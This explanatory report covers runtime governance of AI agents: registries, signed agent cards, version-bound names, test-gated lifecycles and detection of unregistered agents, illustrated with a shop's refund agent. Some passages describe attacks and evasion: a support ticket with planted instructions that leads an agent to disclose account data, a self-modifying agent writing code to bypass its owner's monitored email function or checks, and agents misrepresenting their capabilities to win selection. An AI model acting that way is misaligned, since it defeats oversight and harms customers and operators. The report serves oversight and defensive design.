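# Runtime governance of AI agents: registration, signatures and control of reconfiguration

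## What does it mean to govern an AI agent while it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs cause actions in other systems. For example, an agent can look up an order, pay the refund and send the refund letter itself, whereas a chatbot can write the letter for someone to send. Runtime governance means keeping an agent within the authority its owner gave it for as long as it operates, and keeping enough evidence to show later who allowed what. Approving the agent once is not enough, because staff later edit its instructions, developers connect new tools and suppliers update the model.

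There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, includes in its definition the feature most useful for purposes of control. The model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task, so the same agent may take different steps when it repeats the task.

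An agent's configuration is what it is made of at a given moment: the model, the instructions (text that sets the agent's role and limits), the tools it can call, the permissions on those tools, the memory it stores, and any sub-agents to which it hands work. IMDA's list differs slightly and includes the controls and logs around the agent. All of these can change while the agent keeps its name. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) contrast this with human identity, where a living body persists from one check to the next. An agent has no equivalent, only settings and credentials that someone can rewrite, rotate or steal.

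A reconfiguration is any change to the configuration after approval, whether the operator, a supplier or the agent itself makes it. Kaptein and colleagues regard changes by the agent itself as an emerging concern, because an agent that can execute code could write itself a new email function and so avoid the one its owner monitors. They add that most agents now in companies lack unrestricted code execution.

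### The refund agent

Take an online shop that registers a customer-service agent. The agent may read orders, draft emails and refund up to 50 euros. Over the following months, four changes occur:

- (a) someone corrects a typo in its instructions;
- (b) a manager raises its refund limit to 500 euros;
- (c) the agent gains a tool that exports customer records;
- (d) the supplier of the underlying model replaces the model version.

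The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting the typo and raising the limit may each change a single character. Adding the export tool changes neither the model nor the instructions, but it gives a system that also drafts emails access to customer data in bulk. When the supplier replaces the model, the shop's own files may not change at all.

### The technical vocabulary

Proposals for controlling such changes rely on a few ideas from computer security. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If one character of the data changes, so does the hash, so a program can check with little computation whether a file is still the one that someone approved. But a different hash shows only that the file has changed, not whether someone corrected a typo or added a zero to the refund limit.

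The holder of a secret key creates a digital signature by computing it from the key and the data (in practice, from a hash of the data). Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key signed exactly this data, but the check doesn't show that the data is true. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer, that a public key belongs to a named holder, usually until an expiry date. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes adding a hash of an agent's tools to its certificate.

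Certificates are mainly used for authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether an agent may take a particular action or adopt a particular configuration. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the request it is making.

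An enforcement point is the component that an action must pass through and that can block it. An instruction telling the agent never to refund more than 50 euros makes large refunds less likely but can't block them, so it isn't an enforcement point. A check inside the agent's own code is better, though Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent able to write code could in principle write code that bypasses it. The shop would do better to put the check in front of the payment system, outside the agent's control.

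Two protocols define most of the traffic such a check has to handle. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools and describes each in text. The model reads the descriptions and produces a structured request, which the software around the model passes to the server. The result then enters the model's context, where it can influence the next step. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that has authenticated to an MCP server gains access to every tool on it, with no separate check for each. So unless the shop's software filters the list of tools, the refund agent might acquire its export tool because the server's owner added one, without anyone at the shop editing anything.

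Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card to protect it against tampering, but the card is still the publisher's own description of the agent, and no third party vouches for it.

### How fast the tools multiply

To show how the tool layer has grown, Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unsanctioned agents on company machines, gives the same number. The count comes from a single study, Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, so the second citation is not independent support.

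Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a tool directory called Smithery, then used a language model to discard entries that were not really MCP servers. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 remained. These servers describe 177,436 tools, up from about 4,888 in January 2025, a roughly 36-fold increase in thirteen months. "Action" tools, which alter something outside the agent (such as a file or a bank balance) rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the sixteen months of the study. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

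The download figures are less reliable than the count, because Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download data, and a download records an installation, not a call to the tool. The count omits tools that companies build privately and includes any public project with even one star from another user, which is a low bar. A more serious limit for understanding reconfiguration is that Stein recorded the tools on each server only once. The study therefore gives a good idea of how many new tools an agent could acquire, but it does not measure how often the agent's existing tools change, which may matter just as much for the refund agent.

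### Three moments of control

A company can control an agent at three moments. When the company registers the agent, someone decides whether it should have access to the company's systems, who is accountable for it and what it may do. When the agent's configuration changes, a person or a rule determines whether the existing approval still applies. When the agent acts, an enforcement point allows or blocks each action, such as a refund to a particular customer. Registration might happen once, configuration changes every few weeks, and actions thousands of times a day.

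It is tempting to pick one of these and do it thoroughly.

Suppose the shop relies on registration. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an invented scenario similar to the refund agent's. An organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier, grants broad access at start-up and does not check again. An attacker takes over the component, uses the stored "allow" decisions to reach sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Nothing in the scenario requires unusual skill or luck. Zhou describes the same weakness in credentials. An agent certified to write and test code adds a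 web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its certificate stays valid.

Strict control of changes would stop both of those, provided that registration had recorded an approved configuration to compare against. It would still miss harm from an agent that nobody has reconfigured. According to Zhou, tool definitions determine which actions are possible, while the conversation and data given to the model determine which of them it chooses. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket in which an attacker has planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data. The agent still has the model, tools and permissions its owner approved, and its job is to retrieve tickets and answer queries.

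The remaining option is to check each action. Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the basic unit of authorisation, and the six agencies recommend a central policy decision for each action. But such a check only tests an action against the current rule. Once the limit is 500 euros, a 400-euro refund passes, whether or not the person who raised the limit had the right to do so. The new model version is even harder to catch, because it might grant 45-euro refunds to customers whom the old version would have refused, and every one of those refunds is within the limit.

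*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that an agent with a component swapped for a compromised one still authenticates correctly and requests only permitted actions, and the log of its behaviour is accurate. The paper adds that identity checks, policy checks and records all depend on the agent presenting itself, so they all miss an unregistered agent that never calls the enforcement point.

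Not every agent needs full runtime governance. Oswal and Cadeddu, who sell runtime governance systems, say that checks inside the agent's own process are simpler and sufficient if its actions are few and fixed, it stays within one organisation's systems, and no outsider will ever need proof of what it did. The refund agent came fairly close to meeting these conditions when the shop registered it, except that customers might dispute a refund. It is much further from meeting them with a 500-euro limit and an export tool.

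### Why access control for staff and services fits badly

Companies already use staff directories, roles, gateways and logs to control who may do what. In a paper dated August 2026, Oswal and Cadeddu argue that these tools are designed for either employees or long-lived services, and that agents differ from both in three ways. They work at Aurite AI, which builds a product to fill this gap. The product runs in a small number of private pilots, and they say they report no measured outcomes, so their case depends on its reasoning.

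An employee joins once and stays for years, and an engineer sets up a service that runs for months, but a running copy of an agent may exist for a single task. If a person has to register each copy before it acts, staff will skip the step or run agents outside the system to avoid the queue. This argument is persuasive for running copies but less so for configurations. The refund agent's configuration may last for months while thousands of copies come and go, and Otsuka and colleagues note that existing systems for identifying running software can tell copies apart without enrolling each one by hand. Aurite's own product similarly issues automatic credentials that expire within minutes.

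Agents also choose their own actions. An engineer can list everything a conventional service will call by reading its code, whereas an agent's model selects from its tools and composes the details of each action as it runs. Ordinary controls are too coarse for this. A gateway can open or close the route to the payment system, but the shop needs to know which customer is getting the money and how much. Oswal and Cadeddu perhaps overstate how unpredictable the result is. For the refund agent, the shop can list the three kinds of action in advance, though not the amounts, the recipients or the order of the actions. The stronger claim holds for tools that drive a web browser or run arbitrary code, where even the kinds of action cannot be listed in advance. Stein found that the share of downloads going to such general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50%.

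The remaining difference is that companies often discover their agents rather than provision them. Anyone who can call a model's programming interface can create an agent, so a company has to measure how many it has, and a control system limited to listed agents covers only those whose owners were already cooperating. Of the three arguments, this seems the hardest to answer with existing tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to compare their registry periodically with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent or key missing from it. *Detecting Shadow AI* treats the configuration files that agents leave on a computer as evidence that an agent is installed, even when it is not running. Aurite has written software that searches code for agents, but Oswal and Cadeddu admit that their running system does not use it yet.

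Denying access to unknown agents works only if the system can recognise them as agents. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while the rest run them on shared keys or on credentials inherited from people. An agent that logs in with an employee's password appears in every later record as that employee.

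## What does an agent registry record, and how do the designs differ?

An agent registry is a maintained record of agents. It lists at least each agent's identity, and often its owner, capabilities, approval status and whether its credential or approval has been revoked (withdrawn before it expires). The term covers both directories and admission lists. Callers use a directory to find an agent, for example to look up which one processes refunds and where to send the request. An admission list records which agents a company permits, and an enforcement point checks it before allowing an action.

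The difference matters most when an entry is missing. If the refund agent is missing from a directory, strangers will have trouble finding it but it can go on paying refunds, whereas the enforcement point should stop an agent that is missing from an admission list. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing a registry with the agents actually running, which requires an admission list. Yet most of the designs published in 2025 and 2026 are directories. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the project page for one of them, the Agent Name Service, acknowledges that "applications still decide what a peer may do."

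Directories still affect control, because an agent may use one during a task. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft survey circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), distinguishes between discovery at start-up, for example from a local file, and discovery during a task, when the agent needs something nobody had planned for. If the refund agent finds a translation agent during a task and gives it a customer's letter, the refund agent has gained a sub-agent without anyone at the shop editing its configuration.

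*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the designs on paper, without testing them. Several of its authors helped design two of the five, the NANDA Index and the AGNTCY directory. Parts of the paper are out of date, in particular its description of A2A.

### A card on the agent's own domain

A2A has the simplest design. The publisher puts an agent card at a standard location on its own domain, and anyone who knows the domain can fetch it. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields as a name, a description, a version, the addresses and protocols for contacting the agent, its capabilities, its input and output formats, and its skills. The provider's details, the login methods and any signatures are optional. None of the required fields covers the underlying model, the agent's tools or the limits on its authority.

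Suppose a parcel company has lost a package, and its agent wants the shop's refund agent to repay the customer. With an A2A card, the lookup goes as follows:

1. The parcel agent starts with the shop's domain, which it may have from a configuration file or a catalogue.
2. It requests the card over an encrypted connection. The domain's web certificate lets it verify that it has reached that domain and not an impostor's server.
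3. It reads the card and finds a refund skill, an address and a login method.
4. If the shop signed the card, the parcel agent converts the card to a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that A2A has joined, it then fetches the signing key from a published set and checks the signature.
5. It obtains a login credential from the shop by a separate route and sends its request.

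The parcel company can now be fairly confident that whoever controls the domain published the card. If the card is signed with a key the company recognises, the company also knows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. But it can't verify the refund limit. A manager could raise the limit from 50 to 500 euros without changing the card, and the lookup wouldn't reveal the new export tool or model version either. If the shop does edit the card, callers learn of it only when they next fetch it.

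The 2025 comparison is out of date mainly on signatures. Singh and colleagues describe the card as plain, unsigned data, but version 1.0 of the protocol supports signing, though *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, notes that signing is optional. The file was also renamed in July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, so software written from an older guide may look in the wrong place. Practice seems to be well behind the specification. Lane (2026) reached the conclusion in his title, *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, while building a public catalogue of cards.

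A card also doesn't help a caller who doesn't know the agent's domain. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* suggests a curated registry for companies and marketplaces, but the specification doesn't define a standard interface for one, so a caller may need different software for each registry. Emergence AI's *Agent Registry* points out the missing interface, and Emergence has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells a registry to fill the gap.

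The MCP Registry is a central catalogue for tools. As Singh and colleagues described in 2025, a publisher logs in through GitHub and submits a description of an MCP server. To use a name based on a company's domain, the publisher must also place a code in the domain's records in DNS, the system that turns domain names into internet addresses. Anyone may read the catalogue. Client applications copy it and check for updates, so users rarely contact the registry directly.

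The registry stores descriptions of programs. The programs are hosted on existing package sites, and the registry relies on their security. If the shop finds its customer-export server in the registry, the entry is evidence of who published the server, but not that the server is safe or that the refund agent should have it.

### Claims signed by someone else

The NANDA Index, a project based at MIT, is meant to let other parties vouch for an agent. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) divides each agent's entry in two. A short index record holds the agent's identifier and pointers to further information. A longer document, AgentFacts, holds its capabilities, addresses and certifications as verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed claims. An owner can change the AgentFacts without changing the index. The designers split the entry because they expect billions of agents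 and want the index to receive about 10,000 times fewer updates than DNS would.

For the parcel agent, the same refund request now takes this route:

1. It sends the refund agent's name to the index and receives the record, which includes a time limit for keeping a copy and the index's signature.
2. It checks the signature, which shows that the index issued these pointers and that nobody has altered them.
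3. It fetches the AgentFacts from the shop's domain, or from a third-party host if it would rather the shop didn't see who was asking.
4. For each claim that matters, it checks who signed it, whether it trusts that issuer, whether the claim has expired and whether the issuer has revoked it.
5. It takes an address from the AgentFacts, logs in and sends its request.

An auditor could certify, for example, that the refund agent asks for proof of loss before it pays, and the parcel company could verify the auditor's signature without trusting the shop. An ordinary A2A card doesn't offer this. How far a caller can rely on the certification depends on who issued it. In the sample AgentFacts that Raskar and colleagues print, Salesforce both owns the agent and issues the certification. The scheme also lets a caller skip the AgentFacts and go straight from the index record to the agent, but the caller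 then gets little more information than an A2A card would provide.

The refund agent's four changes are hard to detect here too. If the shop raises the limit, the auditor's claim remains correctly signed until it expires or the auditor learns of the change and withdraws it. Raskar and colleagues also leave open whether an agent may update its own AgentFacts, which is a substantial omission for agents that can reconfigure themselves.

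The paper presents revocation in under a second as one of the design's guarantees, relying on credentials that last less than five minutes and revocation lists that callers consult when they interact with the agent. But it reports no measurement of revocation time and lists formalising revocation protocols as future work. Its sample index record allows callers to keep a copy for an hour, and its sample certification lasts a year. A caller that relies on a stored copy without consulting the list could act on a revoked claim until the copy expires.

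The size limit has a similar problem. Index records are supposed to fit in 120 bytes, but the three web addresses in the sample record total 158 characters, and the signature adds another 64 bytes. A compressed format might fix this, but it is still safer to read the paper's figures as targets.

### Names tied to a domain and a version

The Agent Name Service (ANS) makes the version part of an agent's name. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), described a registration authority and certificates for agents. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, simplified the names and added a public log. Under their draft, the refund agent's name might combine version 1.0.0 with a subdomain of the shop's website.

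To register its agent, the shop submits the domain, the version, at least one contact address and a request for a certificate. The registration authority sets an automated challenge that only someone in control of the domain can complete. It then handles an ordinary web certificate for the domain, which stays valid when the agent is updated, and an identity certificate for this version alone. The authority writes the registration to a transparency log, a record that its operator can extend but cannot rewrite without leaving evidence. Finally, the shop publishes DNS records that direct callers to the log entry.

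The caller chooses how much of this to check. In the draft, "bronze" is an ordinary certificate check, "silver" adds a comparison with the certificate's fingerprint in DNS, and "gold" adds a check of the log. If the log is unreachable, the caller falls back to the silver check and records that it did so.

Of the directories, ANS comes closest to requiring a record of each reconfiguration. Under the draft, an operator that changes what an agent runs or can do must assign a new version number and register that version. Raising the refund limit or correcting the typo would therefore require a new registration. However, the operator has to declare the change. If the shop edits the limit without declaring it, its certificates and log entry remain valid. The draft provides for monitors that compare an agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but they do not inspect the running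 software. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what software is running to future work.

ANS does not fully address two of the examples that its own draft gives as motivation. In one, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly replaces its model. ANS would record the replacement only if the supplier reported it. In the other, an impostor sets up a look-alike domain. Basic registration tests control of a domain, so the impostor could register the look-alike. To tell the two domains apart, a caller would need the optional evidence about the organisation behind each, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard number for companies).

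In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard. It promises that users can verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains unchanged, which is more than the draft specifies. The specifications on the project's site are still drafts, and the April version expires on 15 October 2026. A month before the announcement, the Linux Foundation launched DNS-AID, a related project that publishes agents' addresses through DNS without a central registry. Courtney and colleagues see the two as complementary, with DNS-AID for locating an agent and ANS for deciding whether to trust it.

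The domain registrar GoDaddy already runs an ANS registry with a search page and self-service publishing. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a stricter rule than the April draft's, in which any change of version immediately revokes the previous identity certificate. The draft lets old and new versions remain active together and sets no deadline for retiring the old one. This gives callers time to migrate, but two versions of a refund agent, one with a 50-euro limit and the other with a 500-euro limit, could both hold valid registrations, and a caller would have to notice which one it had reached.

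The draft's performance figures are requirements, and Courtney and colleagues report no tests of them. Revocation of an identity certificate should become visible within five minutes, and a monitor should detect a change in DNS records within 24 hours. An agent that pays thousands of refunds a day could therefore pay thousands before a monitor detects a DNS change.

### Records identified by their content

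*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), by Muscariello, Pandey and Polic of Cisco, describes a directory that identifies each record by a hash of the record instead of by a name. A caller can check a record from a server it doesn't trust by recomputing the hash and rejecting the record if the result doesn't match the identifier. Nobody can edit a record in place, because any edit creates a record with a new identifier.

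To search, a caller names a skill, such as summarising text, and may add a field of work or a feature. A lookup table spread across many computers connects each term to a list of record hashes. The caller's software keeps the hashes that appear on every list, then uses the same table to find where copies of those records are stored. If the list for a field of work is missing, the software ignores that condition, which seems unwise because a search for healthcare agents could then return agents from any field. The paper treats this as graceful failure, but a company using the filter to meet a regulatory requirement would presumably prefer no results.

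Publishers can sign records through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an organisation's login, so they don't have to guard a long-lived key. Signing is optional, and each client sets its own policy on unsigned records. To remove an agent, the publisher issues a new list that omits it. However, a caller that saved the old record's hash can still fetch the record from any store that kept it, and the hash will still match. The method therefore works well for checking that a record hasn't changed, but much less well for checking that it is still approved.

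### Directories that companies run

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID extends the directory that many companies already use for staff accounts. According to Singh and colleagues, agents built in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry appeared in it automatically in 2025, and administrators could manage them with the tools they used for people and services. Microsoft had announced, but not yet released, narrower access tokens and wider access rules for agents. Singh and colleagues put off a fuller assessment until Microsoft published technical documentation, so this account lacks detail and is dated. Automatic listing is useful because it doesn't rely on staff to register agents, but it doesn't by itself reveal agents built with another supplier's tools.

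Google's Agent Registry comes closest to an admission list, because Google's gateway checks it for approved destinations. The gateway can block the refund agent from connecting to a service that is not on the list. This protects only traffic that passes through the gateway, and approving the payment system as a destination does not limit the size of a refund.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype modelled on the registries programmers use to share software packages. Each publisher would submit a manifest, a machine-readable list of the agent's capabilities, permissions and dependencies. The registry rejects manifests that don't fit its schema and stores the rest under their hashes. Separate evidence records link a claim about a version of the agent to a test of that exact version. A log that nobody can rewrite records each change of status, such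 as deprecation or revocation, with its time and reason.

By default, AgentHub doesn't supply versions marked as revoked or retired. It does not run agents, so it has no means of stopping a copy that is already at work. (Who may approve or retire an agent, and how a company carries that out, is a matter of procedure that most of these designs leave to their users.)

The table compares the designs apart from Google's, whose distinguishing feature is the gateway. The years show the age of the description.

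| Design | Who may write an entry | Signed parts | How a change or revocation reaches callers | Effect of a missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card (2026) | Whoever controls the domain | The card, optionally | Callers fetch the card again | Blocks nothing |
| MCP Registry (2025) | GitHub users, with a DNS check for domain-based names | None described; relies on login and the DNS check | Client applications check for updates | Blocks nothing |
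| AGNTCY directory (2025) | Publishers using a participating registry | The record, optionally | A new list replaces the old one | Blocks nothing; clients may refuse unsigned records |
| Entra Agent ID (2025) | Microsoft's agent-building tools, automatically | None described; relies on access tokens | Microsoft updates the directory | Depends on the company's access policy |
| NANDA Index (2025) | Owners, directly or through a company's registry | Index record by the index; AgentFacts by issuers | Stored copies expire; callers consult revocation lists | Blocks nothing; callers set their own trust rules |
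| ANS draft (2026) | Domain holders, after the authority's check | Certificates and log entries | New registration, log, DNS and certificate revocation | Blocks nothing unless the caller insists on an entry |
| AgentHub (2025) | Publishers whose manifests pass validation | Manifests, as planned | Status log, which search and retrieval respect | Registry cannot supply the agent; running copies continue |

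In most rows, then, the caller decides how to treat an agent with no entry. A parcel company could refuse to deal with agents that lack an ANS registration, and if enough companies did the same, registration would become compulsory in practice. That would still not help the shop control its own refund agent, because the payment system must check whether the agent has approval, and a public directory doesn't affect that check unless the shop connects it to the payment system.

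### What has been tested

Very few test results are available for these designs. Muscariello and colleagues describe ways to make searches faster but give no timings for a running directory. Singh and colleagues rate the designs on security and scalability from their documentation alone. The main experiment, from AgentHub, is about finding agents.

Pautsch and colleagues set up eight working agents in four pairs, each with overlapping skills. They wrote 24 requests that more than one agent could plausibly handle and chose the best match for each in advance. One request asked for an agent to diagnose crashes that occur only when many users are active at once. A keyword search of the agents' A2A cards ranked the right agent first for 18 of the 24 requests. Combining keywords with a comparison of meaning raised this to 20 and took about half a second.

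Pautsch and colleagues then added a stage in which the system interviews the leading candidates before recommending one. The right agent came first less often, in about 74% of cases, but was in the top three slightly more often, in 99% of cases compared with 96%. Each request took 101 seconds on average. They defend the interviews more as a source of evidence about what agents can do than as a way to rank them. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that the evidence is useful. They also observed that agents could misrepresent their capabilities to win selection, which is a serious weakness for a method that relies on asking them.

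With 24 requests, a difference of two or three correct answers could easily be chance. More importantly, the test used A2A cards and a recommendation system built on ANS, so it didn't examine AgentHub's manifests, evidence records or status log, the parts most relevant to governance. It is also unclear how much of the prototype existed at the time. The paper presents manifest validation and the status log as implemented, but its roadmap schedules both, along with signature checks, for January to March 2026.

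The evaluation plan from Pautsch and colleagues includes the tests that would matter most for runtime governance. They propose controlled studies of publishing friction, which would measure how much effort a submission takes, how often publishers fill in manifests correctly, and how often the registry's checks block legitimate agents compared with harmful or low-quality ones. Friction matters because Oswal and Cadeddu expect staff to avoid any registration step that slows them down. After deployment, Pautsch and colleagues would also track how long disputes take to resolve and whether a few publishers come to control most of the names.

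The planned evaluation would subject the registry to coordinated spam and disputes over names. A separate set of attacks would include names that resemble popular agents, false identities, manifests that request excessive permissions, and harmful updates to previously safe agents. The evaluation would measure how many attacks succeed under different rules and how long the registry takes to detect and contain them.

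To test emergency revocation, they would first create a realistic level of activity, with frequent releases and key changes, and then revoke agents. They intend to measure how long each revocation takes to reach mirror copies and caches, how often client software respects it, and when an out-of-date copy leads someone to reuse an unsafe agent. Their roadmap scheduled the revocation tests for April and May 2026, and the attacks for between June and August.

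## How does a registry decide which agents enter and leave service?

A registry can record that an agent is approved or revoked while leaving the decision to the registry's operator. In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) propose that test results should control that decision. They object that existing registries let agents advance on manual approval without tests, stay in service for months without being retested, and remain listed after a newer version has replaced them. They built a demonstration on AgentCore, the agent platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

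### From draft to retirement

In this scheme, a new agent enters the registry as a draft, untested and hidden from other agents. An approved agent has passed a first evaluation and may enter a limited trial. A published agent handles real requests and appears in the registry's search results. A deprecated agent is being phased out. A retired agent has left service, though the registry keeps its test history for audit.

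| Change of state | What it requires | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Draft to approved | Passing scores on six measures | Software checks the scores and submits the agent for approval |
| Approved to published | Continued passes over several evaluations | A person signs off |
| Published to deprecated | A score below its minimum, a newer version that passes, or an out-of-date evaluation | Software, after an alarm |
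| Deprecated to published | A new evaluation that passes on every measure | Re-evaluation, then renewed approval |
| Deprecated to retired | End of the grace period, with no callers or traffic left | Scheduled clean-up |
| Published to draft | A critical failure, such as a data breach | Emergency rollback |

The six measures are faithfulness to the source data, correctness, accurate use of tools, helpfulness, speed and the rate of harmful answers. Correctness, for example, must reach 0.90 and helpfulness 0.70. The rate of harmful answers may be as high as 5%, which seems lenient for an agent with access to money. An agent handling 2,000 requests a day could give 100 harmful answers and still meet that limit.

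An evaluation also expires, after seven days in the demonstration. The registry then marks the agent as stale and starts a new evaluation, and the agent stays in service until the result arrives. If the shop moves its refund agent to a new model, the new version gets its own draft record, takes the same tests, and replaces the old version only if it passes them all and has a higher overall score. If the supplier changes the model without telling the shop, the registry has no new draft to test. The design also scores a sample of live requests and demotes a published agent when a score falls below its minimum. This could catch the change before the next scheduled evaluation, but only if the change lowers a score.

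The scheme builds on a process model from Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. They reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools and concluded that fixed tests suit agents badly, because agents keep changing after release and test questions can leak into a model's training data. Kang and Wang summarise the model as six requirements, which they apply as follows:

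- **D1, coverage of the whole life cycle:** every change of state requires an evaluation.
- **D2, a mix of measures:** an agent must pass on each measure, so a good average can't hide a bad result.
- **D3, testing the whole system:** evaluators examine the agent's steps and tool calls as well as its answers.
- **D4, adaptive evaluation:** alarms and out-of-date results trigger new tests.
- **D5, closed feedback:** scores change an agent's status automatically.
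- **D6, human oversight:** a person approves publication.

Combining automatic demotion with human approval for publication makes sense because a mistaken demotion somewhat reduces availability, while a mistaken promotion gives authority to an unsuitable agent. However, Kang and Wang are inconsistent about when a person gives approval. Their rules require it before publication, but their sample code places it earlier, at the move out of draft. AWS's *GetRegistryRecord*, the reference page for registry entries, lists an approved status but no published or retired one, and approved entries already appear in search. A company would therefore have to put the extra check before publication in its own software. AWS's *Key capabilities* also describes an auto-approval setting, intended for development environments, that removes the person from AWS's process entirely.

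### Six agents, five questions each

The demonstration used six agents that answer questions about employees, pay, leave and compliance. Each had four tools connected to invented data. Kang and Wang built the agents from three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro) and deployed each model both on AgentCore's managed service and on infrastructure that the customer supplies. They registered all six agents as drafts and gave each five prompts.

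Five of the agents scored 1.0 for correctness. The managed Nova Pro agent scored 0.80, below the 0.90 minimum, but it was still marked as passed and approved. On that score, its approval broke the scheme's central rule that no agent advances without passing scores. A later table lists Nova Pro's correctness as 1.0 without explaining the difference.

Kang and Wang then tested the models in longer conversations, where Nova Pro's helpfulness fell to 0.22. Both Nova Pro agents stayed at the "approved" stage, while the four Claude agents were ready for publication and moved up. Nova Pro's overall score was still 0.859, because performance in long conversations counts for only 10% of it, and Nova Pro offered the most quality per dollar of the three models. A company choosing by overall score and quality per dollar would have picked the model that handled follow-up questions worst.

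Kang and Wang describe the work as architectural validation, which is fair. It shows that AWS's services can be connected so that evaluations write scores into an agent's record and software acts on them. It provides very little evidence about whether the scores are accurate. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, an agent that is correct 80% of the time will answer all five prompts correctly about one time in three. An agent that is correct exactly 90% of the time will fail about four times in ten, because one mistake puts it below the minimum.

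There is even less evidence for the later stages. No agent went seven days without an evaluation, so Kang and Wang backdated the timestamps to check that the software would detect such a gap. They simulated a demotion by asking what would have happened if Nova Pro had been published, and they report no actual retirement. The abstract's claim to have exercised the complete life cycle is therefore too strong.

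They also conclude that continuous evaluation is cheap, at $2.10 a month per agent compared with $84 for 10,000 interactions with the Sonnet agent. But the $2.10 pays for four rounds of five prompts. At the same rate, four rounds of 500 prompts would cost $210 a month, more than the 10,000 interactions.

### When a score grants authority

Kang and Wang report that Nova Pro passed the single-turn tests and failed only when they added longer conversations. Any score can miss failures like this, because it measures performance only on the tasks someone chose to include.

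Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on fifty typical claims, all for less than 50 euros. Raising the agent's limit to 500 euros wouldn't change its score, and neither would adding the export tool, unless a test happened to involve it. A good score shows that the agent can handle small refunds, but not that it should have the authority to make large ones or export customer records. Kang and Wang's sample record lists an agent's tools but no limits on their use. They suggest that the scheme also improves security because an agent that fails a security evaluation can't be published, but none of the evaluators they list tests whether an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker.

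When promotion is automatic, whoever writes the test questions, sets the minimum scores or can edit the stored results decides which agents get access, perhaps without realising it. In Kang and Wang's design, a small program reads the scores from the agent's own record before submitting it for approval. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, the agent's publisher writes and revises that record while it is a draft. Kang and Wang describe no control to stop a publisher from entering a passing score. Letting only the evaluator write scores would close this gap, but someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's promotion would still need to choose the tests.

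Demotion also restricts an agent less than the term suggests. Kang and Wang define a deprecated agent as one that callers can still find, with a warning, but then report that search excludes it. AWS likewise removes deprecated entries from search. Kang and Wang call the result self-governing because an agent that performs badly loses its callers. That may work when other agents search the registry each time they need an agent. But customers reach the refund agent through the shop's website, so it would keep paying refunds unless the payment check included its registry status.

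### Finding agents that nobody registered

None of these rules affects an agent that never entered the registry. Suppliers have begun to fill registries automatically. AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August with a feature that detects agents across all of an organisation's accounts. The feature covers only agents and gateways hosted on AgentCore, and AWS holds each new entry for approval unless the company has turned on auto-approval. An entry can also go out of date, because AWS copies the agent's version number when it first detects the agent and doesn't update it afterwards. The registry may therefore list version 1 while version 7 is running.

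Microsoft (2026) is extending its Agent 365 product to agents that employees install on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw. It also has a preview feature that imports agents from AWS and Google Cloud. *AI Trust OS* (2026) instead describes software that reads the records monitoring services collect from AI systems and creates a registry entry for any system that lacks one. This can find unregistered agents, but only those connected to monitoring.

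Searching employees' computers for agents is hard because agents behave much like ordinary software. For example, both an agent and a program that installs software packages contact a remote service and run commands. *Detecting Shadow AI* tests detection with pairs of programs that behave identically, except that the agent contacts a language model and the harmless program contacts an unrelated service. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged all the harmless programs. A detector that also checked which service each program contacted flagged none of them, and found all 12 test agents in most of its runs.

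The test used artificial agents on a single computer, so it doesn't show how well the detector would work across a company. The detector missed very short-lived agents, and a scan caught intermittently running agents only about a third of the time.

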